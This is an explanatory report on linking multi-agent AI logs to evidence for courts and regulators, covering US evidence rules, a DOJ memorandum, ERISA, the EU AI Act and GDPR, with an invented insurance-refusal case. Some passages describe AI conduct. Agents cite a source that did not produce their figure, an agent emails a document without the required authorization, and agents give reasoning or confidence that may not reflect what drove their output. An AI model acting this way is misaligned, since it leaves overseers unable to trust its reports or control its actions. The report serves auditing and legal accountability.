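# Linking the reasoning logs of multi-agent AI systems to evidence for legal scrutiny

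## What agent logs contain and what it means to link them to evidence

A multi-agent AI system is a set of programs, each built around a language model, that divide a task among themselves and pass messages, files or memory to one another. Some of these tasks end in a decision about a person, such as whether to lend them money or pay their insurance claim. The software that runs the agents keeps a log of what they read, did and wrote. If someone later disputes the decision, the log may be the only record of how it was made, and a court, regulator or prosecutor will want to use it to find out which evidence the decision relied on. Linking the log to the evidence means connecting each statement in the decision to the documents and steps behind it, in a way that the other side in the dispute can check.

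### Agents and delegation

A language model by itself turns one text into another. An agent is a larger program with a language model inside it. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent roughly as a model that supplies understanding and planning, inside a program that supplies memory, tools and a loop of action and feedback. A tool is any function the model can have the program run, such as a database query or a web search. Anthropic's guide for companies, *Building Effective AI Agents*, describes the loop. After a user sets a task, the agent makes a plan, calls a tool and adjusts the plan based on the result, repeating this until it finishes or reaches a stopping point such as a pause for human review. At each step, the model can use only what it learned in training and the text the program gives it for that step, which engineers call the context.

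In a hierarchical system, one agent, called the orchestrator or supervisor, splits the task, assigns the parts to specialist agents and combines their results. Anthropic's guide describes a related arrangement for loan applications, in which one agent collects credit reports and financial statements and several others then assess different risks in parallel. A supervisor uses a specialist much as it uses a tool, sending a request and receiving an answer. If the specialist delegates to specialists of its own, the supervisor deals only with the first specialist and has no information about the further delegation. The agent that writes the final decision may therefore have had only another agent's account of the underlying documents in its context.

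Two ordinary engineering features make it harder to trace a decision back to the documents behind it. Agents can store notes in files that persist between sessions, so a fact from last month's case can enter today's case. When the context grows too long, the program can also clear old tool results from it, so a document that an agent read early on may be gone from its context by the time it writes its conclusion.

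### The trace

The trace of a run is the record of its prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls and their results, memory reads and writes, messages between agents, and outputs. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on the subject, uses the word in this sense. A trace on its own only lists these items in chronological order. To show how they relate to one another, engineers arrange them into a provenance graph, which records the run as items and steps joined by typed links.

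OpenAI's *Tracing*, the documentation for the company's agent dashboard, includes a recorded run in which a root agent delegated work to two subagents that ran at the same time. The whole turn took 1 minute 37 seconds, and the trace holds 11 model responses and 10 tool calls. In five of the tool calls, the root agent started its subagents or waited for them; two others fetched documents. The three agents processed 252,468 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), of which the models wrote 2,699 and the rest were input. An investigator who wants to know what such a run relied on has to find a few influential passages in all that input, much of which may have made no difference.

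The same documentation describes gaps in the traces. An agent's instructions appear only if the software recorded them, and a tool's result appears only if it is available. For one common kind of tool call, the panel labelled "Result" can be empty because the dashboard stores the response under "Call", so a hasty reader could conclude that the tool returned nothing. OpenAI builds traces after a turn ends, and an export contains only those that exist when it is requested. A trace file can therefore lack things that happened, even if no one meant to hide them.

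### The chain of thought

Many models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before or alongside their answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm. In a typical response, the model notes that the third side is missing, applies Pythagoras's theorem to get 13 cm, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. This text looks like the plain-language account of reasons that a court would ask for, but it may not describe what produced the answer.

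Agent logs often don't contain the model's raw reasoning. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, the company does not expose this reasoning and provides a summary only on request. The interface does report the number of reasoning tokens, which in one example was 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens the model produced. Anthropic also returns a summary, which developers can switch off, and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning for them to pass back in later turns. An insurer that rents models on these terms cannot give a court the raw reasoning, because it never had a readable copy. An insurer that runs a model with published weights on its own machines could log all of the reasoning.

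### A constructed case

The following case is invented, and it serves as the running example from here on. A claimant asks an insurer to pay for knee surgery. Four agents handle the claim: a retriever, which gathers the documents; a clinical reviewer; a policy reviewer; and a decision writer. They refuse it. The items that matter are these:

- P, a clause of the policy, requires six weeks of physiotherapy before surgery.
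- N, a note from the claimant's clinic, shows eight weeks completed.
- M, a memory item left over from another claim, gives three weeks.
- S is the retriever's summary, which repeats the figure from M without naming M.

The policy reviewer also reads M directly, so it enters the work by two routes. The refusal letter gives the length of the completed physiotherapy as three weeks and cites P and N.

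According to the letter, the policy requires six weeks and the claimant did three. Both points have a source, so the letter looks in order, but anyone who opens N will see that "three" is wrong. Finding out where that figure came from is much harder, because neither the letter nor the summary mentions M, and only the trace can show that M was present.

### Four questions inside "is it traceable?"

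The insurer's engineers might well say this decision is traceable because they have a log, while the claimant's lawyer might say it isn't because the cited note contradicts the letter. They would be using "traceable" in different senses. The word has at least four, and a decision can be traceable in any one of them while failing the rest.

| Question | How to settle it | An example with "yes" here and "no" to the other three |
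|---|---|---|
| Is the record genuine and complete? | Examine how the software made the log and who has held it since. | An intact log shows an agent refusing a claim for want of an X-ray that the policy does not require, and citing a parking receipt that it never opened. |
| Do the sources support the claims? | Read the source and the claim side by side. | A letter rightly cites a clinic note for eight weeks of treatment, but the agent guessed the figure without opening the note and refused although six weeks suffice. Half the log is missing. |
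| Did the sources influence the conclusion? | Change or remove a source and run the system again. | Another patient's file turns an approval into a refusal. It proves nothing about this claimant, whom the policy covers, and somebody has deleted it from the log. |
| Does the answer satisfy the legal rule? | Apply the rule to the established facts. | An agent that refuses every claim refuses one that the policy does exclude. It cites an unrelated page and keeps no log. |

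Whether the record can be trusted as genuine depends largely on who has held it. Wang and colleagues compared the published descriptions of observability and provenance systems and found no mention of tamper-evident logs, which are built so that later changes can be detected. They conclude that without such protection, a trace deserves only as much trust as the party that holds it. In the constructed case, that is the party that refused to pay. Completeness matters just as much here, because if the log lacks the retriever's reading of M, the figure in S looks like something the retriever found in the claimant's own papers.

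A complete record can still leave open whether the agents were right and whether their stated reasons affected the outcome. *AgenticSimLaw* (2026) describes a simulated juvenile courtroom in which agents debate before the system makes a prediction. The system saves every utterance, including the agents' private planning. Its developers found that the agents' reported confidence did not correlate with their accuracy, and they advise treating the transcripts as plausible explanations rather than as objective evidence of correctness. They also say the transcripts help auditors understand which features influenced the outcome. A transcript alone cannot show this, because it records the reasons the agents wrote down, and those reasons may not have affected the outcome.

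A source supports a claim if its content warrants the claim. Wang and colleagues point out that a third party can judge this from the two texts alone, provided everyone has agreed beforehand how strong the warrant must be. Support does not depend on whether any agent opened the source. P supports the requirement as the letter states it. N contradicts the letter's figure, so citing it harms the insurer's case. M may be accurate about the person it was written for, but that person is not this claimant.

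*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents one way to look for such trouble in a trace. The method breaks the user's goal into small requirements and records, for each one, whether the agent's next action treats it as resolved and whether anything in the trace supports doing so. In the insurance case, one requirement would be "establish how many weeks of physiotherapy the claimant completed", which the agents plainly treat as resolved. A mismatch between behaviour and evidence does not by itself prove that the agent's information is false, and the method does not assess whether the final answer is correct.

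A source influenced the conclusion if, without it, the conclusion would have been different or less likely. Ordinary logging cannot establish this at any level of detail. The software can record that it supplied M to the policy reviewer, but an agent may receive ten documents and depend on one. The order of the log proves little either, because a step that comes after a document need not have depended on it. The letter's citation of N is only the system's own assertion about its sources, and N may have had no effect on the outcome. Wang and colleagues describe almost exactly the situation of M when they warn that a false memory item can cause an action while supporting nothing. In the insurance case, the suspicion that M influenced the letter is strong, because the only other item behind the letter that gives three weeks is the summary S, which repeats the figure from M, but it remains a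 suspicion until somebody runs the system again without M.

People most often confuse support with influence, and the confusion does real damage in a dispute. Lawyers are used to citations that show both, because a judge cites the document that persuaded her and the reader can check whether it should have. The refusal letter cites a document that does not support its figure, which probably came from another document that the letter does not cite.

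That leaves the legal rule. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) starts from the duty of courts to give decisions that a reader can trace to statutes, interpretations and precedents. It lists ways in which language models fall short of this duty, such as inventing authorities and conflating distinct legal requirements. An agent might count six weeks since the first appointment as six weeks of physiotherapy. The decision would then be wrong even if the record and the sources were complete and accurate. In the constructed case, the rule is easy to apply once the facts are established, because eight weeks satisfies P and three does not. The letter gives no other ground for refusal, though one might exist.

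### Who needs the answer

The useful finding for the claimant is short: the refusal relied on a figure of three weeks, but the clinic's own note shows eight. A raw trace would do little to help the claimant see this. Vineis and colleagues observe that traces are often too long and complex for people without technical training to inspect, and that existing tools mostly serve developers who are looking for faults. The insurer does need to look for the fault, because it has to find out how a note from one claim got into the memory that agents consult for another, and how many other letters contain facts from someone else's claim.

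A regulator would start from that last point, because a leaking memory calls for much more than correcting a single bad letter. Zhu and colleagues count the opacity of agents' reasoning among the main risks of these systems because, in regulated fields, nobody can audit a conclusion without tracing how the agents reached it. A judge has the narrower task of deciding one dispute under one set of rules, and needs to know which links in the insurer's account come from the software's own records and which someone inferred later.

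The claimant's lawyer's expert needs the most information, because that expert did not run the system and has no reason to take the insurer's word for how it behaved. To test whether M changed the outcome, the expert needs the full trace, the same models with the same settings, and a way to rerun the claim without M. A summary or a diagram of the links that the insurer's engineers consider important is not enough.

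## Deciding which legal question the record must answer

Legal scrutiny of an automated decision can involve several tests, and the record has to show something different for each. A judge deciding whether to admit a log as evidence has to know whether it is genuine. When an expert draws conclusions from the log, the judge must also decide whether the expert's method is reliable. Someone whose application a company has refused may have a right to a statement of the reasons. Someone who sues over harm from a decision usually has to prove causation, meaning that an error changed the outcome.

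The outcome of the constructed insurance case depends on what the insurer has kept. Suppose it has an ordinary log of the agents' messages and tool calls, which shows that the software gave M, the memory item from another claim, to both the retriever and the policy reviewer. The insurer has held the log throughout, and nothing in it would reveal a later edit. The log lacks the models' raw reasoning because the insurer rents its models. Nobody has rerun the claim without M.

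### Getting the log into evidence

In US federal courts, a party that offers a document must first authenticate it. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party claims it is. Under Rule 901(b)(9), which suits computer systems, the party can describe the process that produced the item and show that the process gives accurate results. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify the output of an electronic process in writing, so the party need not call a live witness.

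The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, discussed two recent cases in the papers for its May meeting. In *United States v. Gafford*, a prosecution over stolen mail, a witness put an Apple AirTag in an envelope addressed to her own home and tracked it to the defendant's house. She couldn't explain how the device worked, but she had first tested it on a mailing to her brother, and the appeals court accepted that as enough. In *United States v. Gogic*, a drug-trafficking case, prosecutors offered spreadsheets of messages that European police had intercepted. Their only evidence of how the files were made was a certificate stating in general terms that they were copies from a storage medium holding data the police had collected. The judge refused to admit the spreadsheets without a further showing of accuracy.

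The insurer should be able to meet this standard by calling an engineer who can describe how the software writes the log. After *Gogic*, relying only on a certificate that the file matches the one on the server looks risky. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, thought the *Gogic* judge had arguably treated a question of reliability as one of authenticity, so other judges may be more lenient.

Authentication does little to address gaps in a log. If the insurer offers only a few pages, Rule 106 lets the claimant demand other parts that the court should, in fairness, consider with them. But the rule doesn't help if the software never recorded an event. A mere suspicion of tampering doesn't help the claimant much either. The committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) for evidence that someone may have fabricated with generative AI, but is holding it in reserve. Under the draft, the challenger would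 have to produce evidence of fabrication before the other side had to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic. The draft would not apply to an employee who deleted a line from a database.

The next obstacle is hearsay, a statement made outside court that a party offers to prove that its content is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay because the other side can't cross-examine the speaker. Rule 803(6) makes an exception for business records. Someone with knowledge, or someone relying on information from such a person, must have made the record at or near the time of the event. The business must have kept the record in the course of regular activity and made such records as a regular practice. A custodian can establish these conditions by testimony or certificate, but the opponent can defeat the exception by showing that the source or the circumstances make the record untrustworthy.

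An agent log fits this framework awkwardly because much of it has no human speaker. In the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, writes that the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, since the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But a person at the clinic wrote note N, so it needs a separate basis for admission, most likely as one of the clinic's business records. If the claimant offers the insurer's letter, the hearsay rule doesn't exclude it, because a party's own statements are admissible against that party under Rule 801(d)(2).

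Rule 803(6) also distinguishes the log from anything the insurer later makes from it. During the run, the software recorded that the policy reviewer had received M, and it makes such entries for every claim. If the insurer's engineers draw a diagram months later to support its case at trial, with arrows from N to the refusal, that diagram isn't a routine record. The insurer would normally need a witness to defend it.

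### Whether the method is reliable

That witness would have to satisfy Rule 702, which governs experts. The party calling the expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. This is a much higher standard than the one for authentication. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed five factors that judges can consider when they assess a method:

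- whether anyone can test it, and has done so;
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential rate of error;
- whether standards exist to control how people use it;
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it.

In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the judge's duty to testimony from engineers and other technical experts, and left judges free to decide which factors on the list suit the case.

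Whether Rule 702 applies to an agent log depends on what a party wants to prove with it. If the claimant offers the log to show what the insurer's system did, the log is evidence of an event, like security camera footage, and needs little beyond authentication. If the insurer offers the clinical reviewer's message to prove that surgery was medically premature, the message serves as a medical opinion, and the court should ask why it should be trusted. If an expert testifies that M caused the refusal, Rule 702 governs the expert's tracing method, and the court must decide in that proceeding how the Daubert factors apply to it.

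Courts have excluded experts who relied on AI they couldn't explain. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a federal judge in Delaware excluded the work of a damages expert who had used a patent-scoring tool but couldn't say how it calculated its scores. In *Matter of Weber*, a New York state case, an expert had checked his figures with Microsoft Copilot but couldn't recall his prompt or say which sources Copilot had used. The judge tried Copilot too and got a different value each time from the same prompt. By contrast, the judge in *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* allowed an engineer to testify who had used ChatGPT only to confirm conclusions he had already reached from long experience.

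An insurer that uses AI agents should read *Weber* first. A log of the exact prompts would have addressed one of the court's complaints, but not the one about varying results, because even a perfect record of one run doesn't show how often the system would reach the same answer again.

### The proposed rule on machine-generated evidence

Rule 702 applies to the testimony of witnesses, so it doesn't cover a machine's conclusion that a party offers without an expert. For instance, a party could offer a face-recognition match through a police officer who ran the program but doesn't know how it works. The Advisory Committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. The published text covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. A court could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements.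 The draft exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments", such as a thermometer.

According to the timeline in *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, by the law firm Proskauer, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 on 2 May 2025 to publish the draft rule, with the Justice Department dissenting. The Standing Committee, which supervises the advisory committees, approved publication in June, and the public could comment from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026. The Advisory Committee counted 59 comments on the rule. Three supported it outright, 27 supported it subject to changes, and 27 opposed it.

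Supporters argued that the gap is real and already does harm. The American Civil Liberties Union pointed to criminal cases in which officers lay the foundation for a tool's output merely by testifying that they used it as they had been taught. Two former federal magistrate judges, Paul Grimm and John Facciola, argued that judges know the Rule 702 factors well and that these are the right ones for AI. Capra also argued that since an expert who relies on AI must show that the AI is reliable, the same proof should be required when the AI's output is offered without an expert.

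Many opponents thought that "machine-generated" would cover emails, dashcam video and fetal heart monitors. Capra replied that the rule covered only output equivalent to an expert's opinion, which excludes dashcam video. He was right about the text, but so many practising lawyers misread it in the same way that the drafting is partly to blame. The American Association for Justice (AAJ, 2026), which represents trial lawyers, criticized the exemption for simple instruments, noting that the committee's leading example, a mercury thermometer, isn't a machine-generated device in the first place.

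The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the rule would probably have the opposite of its intended effect by encouraging parties to introduce unreliable evidence. Others thought it would invite parties to do without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied in a comment letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* that "the status quo already allows this". Her reply seems right, since a rule that adds a requirement can hardly make the evidence easier to admit. But it doesn't settle whether the requirement should be stricter, and the ACLU and the New York County Lawyers' Association both wanted the rule to require an expert in every case.

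The Federal Magistrate Judges Association argued for waiting to see which problems arise in court before anyone wrote a rule, because AI changes quickly and an early rule might soon be out of date.

Two of the less prominent comments dealt directly with logs. Joseph Zaki, a lawyer, proposed that courts look for tamper-evident records, the model version that produced the output, and a way for outsiders to verify that the record is complete. He argued that without these, a judge may have no practical way to evaluate the machine's inference. Robert Thies, another lawyer, listed what a party should disclose, including the settings, any intermediate results, and "what records the system keeps, what is deleted". The committee copied that last phrase almost word for word into its next draft.

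On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule. Furman reports that its members preferred a redraft with several changes:

- It covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence, using a definition from a 2020 statute, and drops the exemption for simple instruments.
- It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.
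- It requires reasonable notice to the other side.

Under the draft note accompanying the rule, judges would consider whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, whether independent bodies have evaluated the system, and how much the opponent knows about its workings. If nobody can explain the process, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown it to be reliable, although an expert could overcome this with studies showing a low error rate. A party relying on a language model could therefore succeed without fully explaining the model's internal workings, provided that someone had measured how often the system goes wrong on similar cases.

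The redraft would need a new round of public comment, and the committee chose to consult technical experts first. According to Proskauer's timeline, the Standing Committee sent the rule back for further study in early June, along with the separate draft on deepfakes. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for at least three years. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) gave 15 October as the date for a small conference of technical experts and practitioners. According to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from Lawyers for Civil Justice, the question for that meeting was still whether the drafts were necessary. In the autumn, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward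 mothballing" the project.

The delay in adopting Rule 707 matters less for the claimant's own proof, because showing that M changed the outcome would take an expert anyway, and Rule 702 already governs experts. The delay matters more if the insurer wants to put the clinical reviewer's conclusion before a jury with only a claims manager to introduce it. Until some version of Rule 707 exists, the claimant would have to challenge that evidence under rules that were not written for it.

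### What prosecutors will ask for

A company may have to account for its agents long before any trial. When prosecutors decide whether to charge a company, they weigh its compliance program, the internal arrangements by which it tries to prevent and detect crime. On 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche issued a memorandum on how federal prosecutors should evaluate these programs. The Department of Justice (2026) announced it as guidance on companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence", the term federal agencies now use for AI under a September executive order. Despite the name, it covers ordinary business software as well as the most advanced models.

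*DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) describes the memorandum's principles in detail, starting with liability. Using AI does not change the elements of an offence. A system's unexpected behaviour isn't in itself a crime, but handing a task to a system doesn't shield the company or its staff from liability. Prosecutors still need a responsible person with the mental state that the offence requires, which for some offences can include wilful blindness.

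Whether a company's controls were weak is also a separate question from whether it is guilty. Under most statutes, deficient controls do not by themselves establish mental state, though there are exceptions such as the Bank Secrecy Act. Nor does misconduct by itself show that the compliance program was ineffective. Catching problems in time to fix and report them can "strongly support" a finding that the program worked, according to a passage quoted in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026).

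Prosecutors are to apply the department's three standing questions to the program as a whole: whether it is well designed, whether it has enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. If a company has delegated work to AI, prosecutors should examine what the company permitted the system to do, who was responsible for oversight, and whether the controls were a reasonable response to the risks. Technical permissions and an instruction to "follow the law" are not enough to establish that a program is effective.

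The principle on records is the most directly relevant to agent logs. Prosecutors should ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its AI systems did, what staff told the systems to do, what staff decided or did themselves, and whether anyone gave a warning. The memorandum's sample questions include whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside suppliers, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

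The memorandum singles out zero data retention, an arrangement under which a model's supplier does not store prompts and outputs, with exceptions that vary by supplier. A business might have good privacy reasons to choose it, particularly for medical files. Prosecutors are to ask whether the choice was reasonable given the risks of how the business used the model, and whether the business kept other evidence. The insurer in the constructed case could choose zero data retention and still fare well on these questions, because its own log holds the prompts and outputs that the supplier discards.

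The memorandum creates no new legal obligations and requires no particular method of keeping records, so an insurer can't break the law by ignoring it. But an insurer that can't show what its agents did may not get credit for its compliance program if prosecutors later consider bringing charges.

A federal prosecutor would have little interest in one mistaken refusal, but might be interested in an insurer that knew its agents were mixing up patients' files and kept sending refusals. The log would then be only part of the evidence. It records M reaching the policy reviewer, but not who decided to let the agents share memory between claims, or whether an employee had warned that this could mix up files. Those facts would be in emails, change requests and meeting minutes, if anyone wrote them down.

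### The duty to state reasons

Some laws require a company to give reasons whether or not anyone suspects it of wrongdoing. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. The statement must give the principal reasons, and citing the lender's internal standards or saying that a score was too low isn't enough. The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". A lender must give the real reason even when the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness.

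That last requirement is hard for a system of agents to meet. A decision writer can always produce a fluent and specific reason, but the lender has to know whether the decision was actually based on it. In the terms used earlier, the lender needs evidence of influence as well as support.

However, the duty to state reasons accurately doesn't require the reasons to be good. Suppose M held another applicant's income and led the agents to refuse a loan. A letter giving "insufficient income" as the reason would name the factor that the system considered, so it might well satisfy Regulation B even though the figure belonged to someone else.

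Regulation B applies to credit, so it doesn't help the claimant who needs knee surgery. If the policy comes from an employer's health plan, a Labor Department regulation on benefit claims, 29 CFR 2560.503-1, requires a refusal to give the specific reasons and refer to the plan provisions behind them. On its face, the letter does both, since it gives the figure of three weeks and cites clause P.

The claimant can then ask, free of charge, for all documents relevant to the claim. These include anything submitted, considered or generated in making the decision, whether or not the plan relied on it. The retriever's summary S clearly qualifies because an agent generated it during that process. The regulation dates from 2000, and its drafters had no reason to settle whether an agent's reading of a document counts as considering it. If it does, M qualifies too, and the claimant could learn that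 M exists without first proving that it affected the decision. The insurer would still have to work out how much of another patient's medical information it could disclose.

### Logs and explanations under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, contains the most explicit logging duties of any law discussed here, and they apply to "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires such a system to be technically capable of recording events automatically over its lifetime. The recorded events must be relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and to monitoring of its operation by the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses it. Article 19 requires the provider, and Article 26 the deployer, to keep the automatic logs under its control for at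 least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

These articles require a record, but it doesn't have to show what a decision relied on. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. They include the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the provider must decide which events matter for the three purposes. A log that noted when each agent started and finished but none of the documents it read would probably be too thin, yet a claimant couldn't cite a specific entry that the text requires. Six months is also short for a coverage dispute, which may not reach a lawyer in that time.

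Article 86 of the Act gives a person the right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a deployer bases the decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

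These provisions would be of little use to the claimant at present. In 2026, the EU's Digital Omnibus package amended the Act to postpone its main high-risk duties. Articles 12, 19 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. Article 86 is in a chapter that the package did not postpone, so its original date of 2 August 2026 appears to stand. But it depends on a classification of high-risk systems that does not apply until December 2027, so a claimant who invoked it before then would face an objection on that ground.

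The system may not be high-risk even then. For health insurance, Annex III lists AI for "risk assessment and pricing", which naturally means deciding whom to insure and at what premium, not whether to pay for an operation. Another entry covers systems that public authorities, or bodies acting for them, use to decide whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare. The same four agents could therefore be high-risk at a public health fund but not at a private insurer.

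### What counts as a meaningful explanation

EU data protection law is already in force and would probably help the claimant more. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions, for instance where the decision is necessary for a contract, but the company must still at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A company can base a solely automated decision on health data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. An insurer whose agents refuse surgery with no human involved would have to justify this under Article 22 before anyone examined the log.

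Article 22 may still apply to a decision even if an employee signs the letter. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Similarly, if an insurer's claims manager approves whatever the decision writer produces, producing that output could itself be an automated decision.

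Article 15 gives people access to their data and to information about how a company uses it. Where an automated decision falls under Article 22, this includes "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court explained that phrase on 27 February 2025 in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. She wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at its assessment, and the firm resisted, partly by arguing that its methods were trade secrets.

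The Court held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand so that the person can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests. National law can't automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is involved.

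Both documents the insurer could send have problems under this judgment. The full log describes the steps in exhaustive detail, which is the kind of answer the Court rejected. The refusal letter is short and readable, but it attributes the three-week figure to N, which is not where the agents got it. An adequate explanation might read: "Our system recorded three weeks of physiotherapy for you, and the policy requires six. With six or more weeks recorded, it would have approved your claim." The claimant could reply at once with the clinic's note. But the insurer would need a basis for the second sentence before sending this explanation, and the log alone doesn't provide one.

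Article 15 also requires a company that has obtained personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned to supply any available information about the source. The insurer has recorded a figure of three weeks against the claimant's name, so the figure is now the claimant's personal data, even though it is false. It appears to have come from M. The log makes that information available, so an honest answer to an access request would disclose it, with the other patient's identity removed.

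### The tests applied to the insurer's log

The claimant may need very little of this to recover the cost of the surgery itself. In an ordinary contract claim, the issue is whether the policy covers the operation, and P and N together provide most of the proof that it does. The reason the insurer got the figure wrong does not affect that issue. The log becomes important if the claimant seeks damages for the mishandling of the claim, or if a regulator suspects that other patients have received similar letters. A damages claim also raises the question of whether the harm would have happened without the error, which is hard to answer when M reached the decision by two routes.

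| Test | What it mainly requires | Would the insurer's log meet it as it stands? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 901, authentication | A genuine record | Probably, if an engineer explains how the software writes the log |
| Rule 803(6), business records | A genuine record, made routinely at the time | Probably for routine entries that count as hearsay; not for a reconstruction made for the dispute |
| Rule 702 and Daubert, experts | A reliable method | No. The log is data for an expert, who still needs a tested method |
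| Proposed Rule 707 | A reliable method | Not in force. The log has no error rate or validation study to offer |
| Justice Department memorandum | A record that permits a reliable account of people and systems | In part. It covers the agents but not the human decisions and warnings |
| Regulation B, credit refusals | Stated reasons that match the factors considered | Does not apply to insurance. In a similar loan case, the log could help to check the letter |
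| US employer health plans | Stated reasons and access to the relevant documents | The letter appears to meet the first part; the insurer would have to disclose much of the log for the second |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | A record, kept for at least six months | Not yet applicable, and a private insurer's claims system may fall outside them |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Stated reasons | Doubtful for the same reasons; the letter also misstates where the figure came from |
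| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Stated reasons that match the procedure actually applied | No. The log is too detailed to serve as an explanation, and the letter is wrong about the source |
| Claim for damages | Proof of causation | No. The log shows that M was present, and nobody has tested whether it changed the outcome |

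## Recording the run and preserving the record

An expert who wants to know whether M changed the insurer's decision can run the claim again without M and compare the results. An ordinary log of messages and tool calls may not be enough, because it might identify a memory item the policy reviewer received only by its number, and the memory store may have changed since. The expert needs every input to each step, and some assurance that the insurer recorded them all and hasn't altered the record.

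### What to capture at each step

At each step, the software should save:

- the complete text that it sent to the model, after any trimming of the context;
- the exact model version and its settings, such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words;
- the text of every retrieved passage, because a web page or database entry may change later;
- the arguments and result of each tool call, with the version of the tool's description that the model saw;
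- the version of each memory item, with its source, its author and the time of writing;
- each message between agents, with the sender, the recipient and the task delegated;
- the authority for the action, meaning who permitted it and exactly what the permission covered.

Much of this list follows the checklists in the survey by Wang and colleagues. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, by a different team (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), reviews 90 studies and sets out ten criteria for comparing logging methods. A method meets the criterion for inputs and results only if it keeps the actual content, not just identifiers, timestamps and a note that the call succeeded. A product that "logs every action" might fail this criterion and record nothing that the claimant's expert could use.

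It is easy to keep poor records of whether an agent's action was authorized. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of a firm whose agent emails documents. The firm says that a person approves every external email. Its policy requires a permission from a separate authorization server, naming the recipient and the exact attachment. The agent sends a document to a press address. Its log contains a confirmation from its chat interface under an employee's account, but the authorization server has no matching permission. The confirmation shows only that the interface registered a click under that account. If the server's log is complete, the email broke the policy.

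The same problem arises if the insurer's rules require a claims manager to approve each refusal. A useful record would come from a system other than the agents and would tie the manager's approval to the exact text of this letter. Even that record would not show whether the manager had opened the clinic's note.

Other omissions come from the software. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, which accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several calls in one reply, the program rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. With one vendor's model, the program rejected replies for this reason or one other in 19 of 28 runs. The saved records looked complete. Some platforms also discard old entries. According to *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026),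 the agent-hosting platform Agentverse keeps only a rolling window of recent logs and has no searchable history.

### The record as a graph

Once the insurer has saved these items, somebody has to work out how they relate. Wang and colleagues do this with a provenance graph made of evidence items and execution steps. An evidence item has content that a person can compare with other content, such as a document, a tool's result or a message. An execution step is an event with an actor and a period of time, such as a database query. A single log line often contains both, so whoever builds the graph must separate, for example, a query from its result.

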